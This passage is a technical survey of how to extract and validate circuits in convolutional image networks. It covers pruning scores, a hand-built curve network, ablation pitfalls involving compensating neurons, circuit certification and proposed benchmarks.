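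Summit's measure of influence can miss some important connections and overrate others. Taking the maximum favours excitation, so an input whose weights are all negative will rarely be selected, and a graph of the car detector would probably omit the inhibition from wheels above and windows below. The measure also counts contributions at positions where the later neuron's gate is closed. Even a large contribution that passes the gate may have little effect on the class score.

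A gradient can address the last two problems because it follows a connection's effect all the way to the target. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, begin with one target neuron and delete weight grids from all the layers below it, trying to leave its activations unchanged. They were dissatisfied with diagrams that show a car detector with only three inputs, because such a diagram neither justifies the choice of inputs nor measures how much of the neuron's behaviour they preserve. If $\theta$ contains the original grids and $\bar\theta$ the remaining ones, the goal is

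$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big|\quad\text{with at most }\kappa\text{ grids left}$$

over a set of images $x_i$. Each grid either keeps its original weights or becomes zero, so the smaller network must already exist inside the larger one.

There are far too many subsets of grids to try them all, so Hamblin and colleagues score each grid separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. Their preferred score, ActGrad, is

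$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\left|a(x,y)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(x,y)}\right|$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the amount that the grid adds to the next neuron's sum at one position, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. This is gradient times activation for a connection instead of a neuron. Because of the absolute value, strong inhibition scores as highly as strong excitation.

Weight size is a poor guide to a connection's effect across several layers. A weight of 5 into a middle neuron that feeds the target with a weight of 0.01 has an effect of only 0.05, while two successive weights of 1 have an effect of 1. Ranking by size would keep the 5 and might delete the path with the larger effect.

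### Keeping only the selected connections

One way to test a selection is to delete everything else and see whether the target neuron behaves as before. Hamblin and colleagues did this for 60 neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They computed the scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, kept between 99% and 0.1% of the grids, and correlated the target's activations before and after pruning. Pruning by ActGrad or either of two other gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than pruning by weight size.

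Some neurons lost their original behaviour quickly, while others kept it with only 0.1% of their grids. In AlexNet, 12,864 grids lead to neuron conv3:56, but 13 of them are enough to produce activations that correlate highly with the original ones. A diagram can show all 13, from the pixels to the neuron. Hamblin and colleagues also extracted separate circuits for terriers and metal from a polysemantic neuron that responds to both.

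The correlations probably overstate somewhat how well the circuits match the original neurons, because Hamblin and colleagues measured them on the same photographs they used to choose the grids. They also took the absolute value of each correlation, so a circuit whose activation fell whenever the original neuron's rose could get a perfect score, though such a circuit would be easy to spot.

Building a neuron from scratch is harder than cutting one out of a network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from InceptionV1's weights how the network assembles its curve detectors, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to do the same. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of the researchers chose these weights without looking at the original ones. The artificial network has around 50,000 parameters, but its design is simple.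 Filters for short edges feed line detectors, line detectors feed detectors for slight curves, and both feed the final curve detectors. The same arrangement repeats at different angles, so understanding one curve detector is enough to understand all ten.

Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks artificial curves of varying radius and angle. Across a range of both, the artificial neurons' activations approximated those of the natural ones. This is strong evidence that the connections they had described are sufficient to detect curves, because the hand-built network, unlike a pruned circuit, has no leftover weights that could explain the result instead.

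However, the hand-built detectors are less robust to colours and textures than the originals, according to the Alignment Newsletter. A test that varies only radius and angle can't reveal this weakness. Some of the omitted small weights may provide the missing robustness, though it could also come from connections that nobody yet understands. The experiment also reproduces only ten neurons, and Gorton found further curve features spread across the layer.

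The pruning results for whole categories are harder to interpret. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports how accurately a pruned circuit can replace the network's output unit for a category. A median of 5.0% of the connections is enough to reach 85% of the original accuracy. But accuracy often rises during pruning before it falls, with a median peak of 188% of the original when 13.3% of the connections are left.

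A faithful copy would score 100%, so a circuit at 188% computes something different from the original unit. The researchers suspect that the full network needs inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and that pruning removes the competition. If so, choosing the circuit with the highest accuracy may remove the network's inhibition. Andrade (2025) set a limit on the loss of accuracy and tested the resulting circuits on new images. The circuits reached 90.9% of the original accuracy on average, but they kept roughly half of the connections, far too many to draw.

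### Circuits that reproduce an output by another route

Even a circuit that scores exactly 100% may not be the one the network uses. Suppose neurons $p$ and $q$ both have an activation of 1 on some photograph, and feed a target $z$ as follows:

$$c=\text{ReLU}(q),\qquad d=\text{ReLU}(p-2q),\qquad z=c+d$$

On this photograph $c$ is 1 and $d$ is 0, so all of the target's activation comes from $q$. If we delete $q$, then $c$ falls to 0, but nothing inhibits $d$ any longer, so $d$ rises to 1 and the target stays at 1. A search for a small circuit with the same output could therefore return $p$ and $d$, even though $d$ was inactive in the original network.

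Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this happens in VGG-16. They wrote a pruning algorithm that satisfies the usual goal of preserving the output with as few neurons as possible, but is designed to find bad solutions. It repeatedly removes the least relevant active neuron and spares the inactive ones. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, when the final circuits contained 10% of all neurons, about 69% of the neurons in them had been inactive in the original network.

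Because a deliberately bad algorithm can show only that the goal permits bad solutions, Khakzar and colleagues also tested a published method, distillation guided routing, which learns a multiplier for each neuron. When every multiplier started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. Random starting values led the method much farther from the originally active neurons. For a photograph of a bird, the top neurons in most of the pruned circuits detected patterns unrelated to the photograph.

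As a remedy, Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contributions in the intact network, using gradient times activation or integrated gradients with a zero baseline. An inactive neuron then has a contribution of zero and can't enter the circuit. In the example, gradient times activation gives 1 to $q$ and 0 to $p$. On the photograph of the bird, the top neuron chosen this way responded to birds' eyes.

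Hamblin and colleagues calculate ActGrad scores on the intact network, which partly protects the scores from side effects of pruning. But they judge the result by running the pruned network, where neurons that were inactive in the intact network can switch on. FORCE, another of their scores, is more vulnerable because it is recalculated after each round of deletions. A simple addition to this kind of test would be to count how many neurons in a pruned circuit were inactive in the intact network.

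### Removing the selected connections

The opposite test removes a circuit and leaves the rest of the network in place. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, used it to evaluate a method that needs only a few example images of a concept. Their score for the connection from neuron $m$ to neuron $n$ in the next layer is

$$|a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial\lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m}$$

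averaged over the examples, where $\lVert a_n\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of neuron $n$'s activation map. An algorithm then selects a fixed number of neurons in each layer. It sweeps back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons that have weak connections to the rest of the circuit, until nothing changes.

The algorithm and the analysis of weights agree in the best-known case, the car detector 4c:447. Given 100 photographs of cars, the algorithm selected this neuron and the same three inputs from mixed4b that Olah and colleagues had found from the weights. It also selected other neurons that respond to cars.

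To test the effect of removing a circuit, Rajaram and colleagues trained a version of InceptionV1 on images they called CatFish. Each image contains photographs of two objects, such as a tabby cat and pajamas, and the network has to name the pair. The 10 objects form 20 pairs. If the network first detects each object and then combines them, removing the tabby circuit should affect every pair with a tabby and no others.

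In their ablation, edge pruning, they run the network normally and save its activations. Then they set the circuit's neurons in one layer to zero, calculate the next layer, and restore the saved values of every neuron in that next layer outside the circuit. They run the rest of the network from there. This cuts the connections between the circuit's own neurons without changing the other neurons in the next layer.

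Removing random neurons, or neurons chosen by weight size, had a negligible effect on accuracy. Removing the most active neurons had a significant effect, and removing the circuits the new method found had a much larger one. Rajaram and colleagues removed the sports car circuit and showed the network images of a sports car and a loafer. The network was then about equally likely to choose any pair that included a loafer. Accuracy on pairs without the removed object rose slightly, because the network no longer mistakenly chose pairs that included it.

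The result for weight size is weaker evidence against ranking by weight than it seems. Weights are the same for every image, so the ranking can't find the neurons for tabbies unless it starts from a neuron that already detects tabbies, whereas Olah and colleagues started from a known car detector. In a separate test on ordinary InceptionV1, Rajaram and colleagues replaced the signals along the paths of the car circuit with signals from a photograph of bananas. Their circuit again affected the output more than one chosen by weights did.

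They also applied the method to CLIP, which can misread a traffic light if someone adds text that names the wrong colour. CLIP classified 3% of such images correctly. The researchers used 50 images to find a circuit for text, then removed it by cutting only 6% of the connections in one layer. CLIP then classified 87% correctly. They had tried several layers and circuit sizes, so 87% may be a little optimistic, but a rise of 84 points is too large for that search alone to explain.

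*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses ablation both to find connections and to test them. The method starts with neurons that a given photograph activates more strongly than 99% of other images do. It sets each of these neurons to zero, records how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls, and follows the largest drops forward through the network. It keeps a connection only if the images that most activate the two neurons also overlap more than average. In a photograph of a scoreboard, for example, it finds separate small circuits for the sky, the flags and the clock.

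To check the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set all their neurons to zero on 100 photographs and measured the network's output score, comparing the result with the effect of removing equally many other neurons:

| Network | Original score | Circuits removed | Neurons outside circuits removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
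| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for these photographs. But the method starts from highly active neurons, while a random selection includes many barely active ones whose removal has little effect. A comparison with equally active neurons would show how much tracing connections helps to identify important neurons. The test also removes whole neurons, so it is weak evidence about whether the connections drawn between them are correct.

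In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This is partly because connected neurons had to respond to similar images, which favours connections that look sensible. That requirement would probably exclude the real connections from InceptionV1's car detector to neurons that mainly detect dogs, because the neurons' top images have little in common.

These methods also tend to leave out inhibition. Kwon and colleagues set negative effects to zero, and Rajaram and colleagues keep the neurons with the highest sums of signed scores. Their circuits can show what helps produce a concept, but finding what suppresses it would require a separate search.

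### Objections to ablation

Ablation can also mislead in the network with $p$ and $q$. Removing $q$ leaves the target at 1, which suggests that $q$ doesn't matter, even though it supplied the target's entire activation. Removing $p$ alone has no effect either, but removing both lowers the target to 0. Kwon and colleagues remove one neuron at a time because testing every combination of $N$ neurons would take $2^N$ runs, so their method could miss a pair of neurons that can replace each other.

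Setting $q$ to zero while $p$ stays at 1 may also create a combination of activations that no photograph produces. The effect then shows how the network reacts to that unusual state, which may differ from how it works on photographs. The inactive neurons that Khakzar and colleagues reported are direct evidence that removing neurons can create such states.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another input avoids setting it to an arbitrary zero, but the result can depend on which input is chosen. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from a language model that has to complete a sentence with a later year. The circuit found for this task can change substantially depending on whether the year in the contrasting sentence ends in "01" or "00". In an image network, bananas are a reasonable contrast to cars, but bicycles also have wheels, so using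 them instead might produce a different circuit.

Ablation can avoid the problem of compensation by restoring the saved activations of other neurons, as Rajaram and colleagues do, so that those neurons can't take over. In the example, holding $d$ at its original value of 0 while removing $q$ lowers the target from 1 to 0, which correctly measures what $q$ was contributing. Without this step, the target stays at 1, which shows that the network can produce the same value without $q$. Ablation alone therefore tests what the network needs, while restoring activations tests what it uses, which is mainly what a connection diagram is about.

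Restoring activations doesn't solve the problem of unnatural states, since the network still receives a mixture of altered and original values. The best reply to this concern is that the effects can be specific. In CatFish, removing the tabby circuit slightly raised accuracy on other pairs. General damage to the network should have lowered it, so such damage is an unlikely explanation there. A drop in one output score, measured alone, doesn't rule out general damage.

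### Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit can also depend on which images the researchers chose. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a guarantee against this that works with any method for finding circuits. They repeatedly delete a random part of the example images, find a circuit from the rest, and count how often each neuron or connection appears. They include it in the final circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that fraction, and otherwise leave it undecided.

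The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions in the set of images, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each image in a run. The formula follows from the fact that a changed image can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. Suppose that $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ are both 0.9. With four changed images, the chance that a run deletes all of them is $0.9^4\approx0.66$, so the changes can alter at most 34% of the runs. A neuron that appeared in more than 90% of runs will still appear in more than 56%. With five changes it could fall just below half, so $r$ is 4.

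Anani and colleagues state the theorem as a guarantee that the decision stays the same, to within the error from using a limited number of runs. The calculation supports a slightly weaker guarantee, that the neuron is still included in a majority of runs. A borderline neuron could fall below 90% and become undecided, but it could not switch from in to out. Tolerating more changes also leaves fewer images for each run. Raising $p_{\text{del}}$ to 0.99 increases $r$ to 50, but with 100 example images, each run then has only about one image.

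Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by the same methods without certification, using ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. On images unlike the original examples, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate and used up to 41% fewer neurons. For the African crocodile, the certified circuit kept a neuron for teeth but not one for birds, which the uncertified method had presumably included because some of the photographs contained birds.

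A stable circuit isn't necessarily correct. A method that ignored the images and always returned the neurons with the largest weights would be perfectly stable, although removing such neurons had almost no effect in CatFish. The accuracy results provide independent support, but they measure whether a circuit preserves the network's behaviour, which Khakzar and colleagues showed it can do through neurons that the network wasn't using.

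### Comparing methods on known connections

Kwon and colleagues made the one fairly direct comparison between methods in image networks. On the last block of ResNet-50, they removed the highest-ranked connections first and measured how quickly performance fell, then added connections in the same order and measured how quickly it recovered. Rajaram and colleagues' gradient-based ranking did slightly better than Kwon and colleagues' own, even though the latter ranks connections by the effect of removing a neuron, which should suit a test based on removal. Kwon and colleagues argue that class performance isn't the right standard for both methods, because theirs looks for many separate concepts in a photograph while the other looks for a single circuit.

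Such disputes are hard to settle when nobody knows the network's true connections. CatFish partly solves this problem because its designers know which objects the network must recognize, but they don't know which neurons recognize those objects or whether the network might use some feature of the whole pair. A method can therefore find neurons with the right effect on the output but draw the wrong connections between them.

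The hand-built curve network would be a stricter test because every weight in it has a known purpose. Researchers could run each method on it without revealing the design and count how many of the intended connections the method recovers, including inhibitory ones. Geirhos and colleagues' altered network, with its hidden switch between feathers and donuts, would test whether a method finds a connection that matters only for some images. But a method could do well on hand-built networks and still fail on InceptionV1, unless someone adds polysemantic neurons and a long tail of small weights to the hand-built ones.

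Planting a connection in a trained network would be more realistic. Researchers could add a neuron to mixed4b, give it a chosen grid of weights to the car detector, and retrain the rest of the network with that grid fixed. They could plant some connections that excite, some that inhibit, and some whose effects cancel along two paths. They would first have to confirm that each planted connection still affects its target on photographs, because retraining might have changed other weights to offset it. Each method would then rank all the connections into the car detector, and researchers would score it by how near the top it placed the planted ones.
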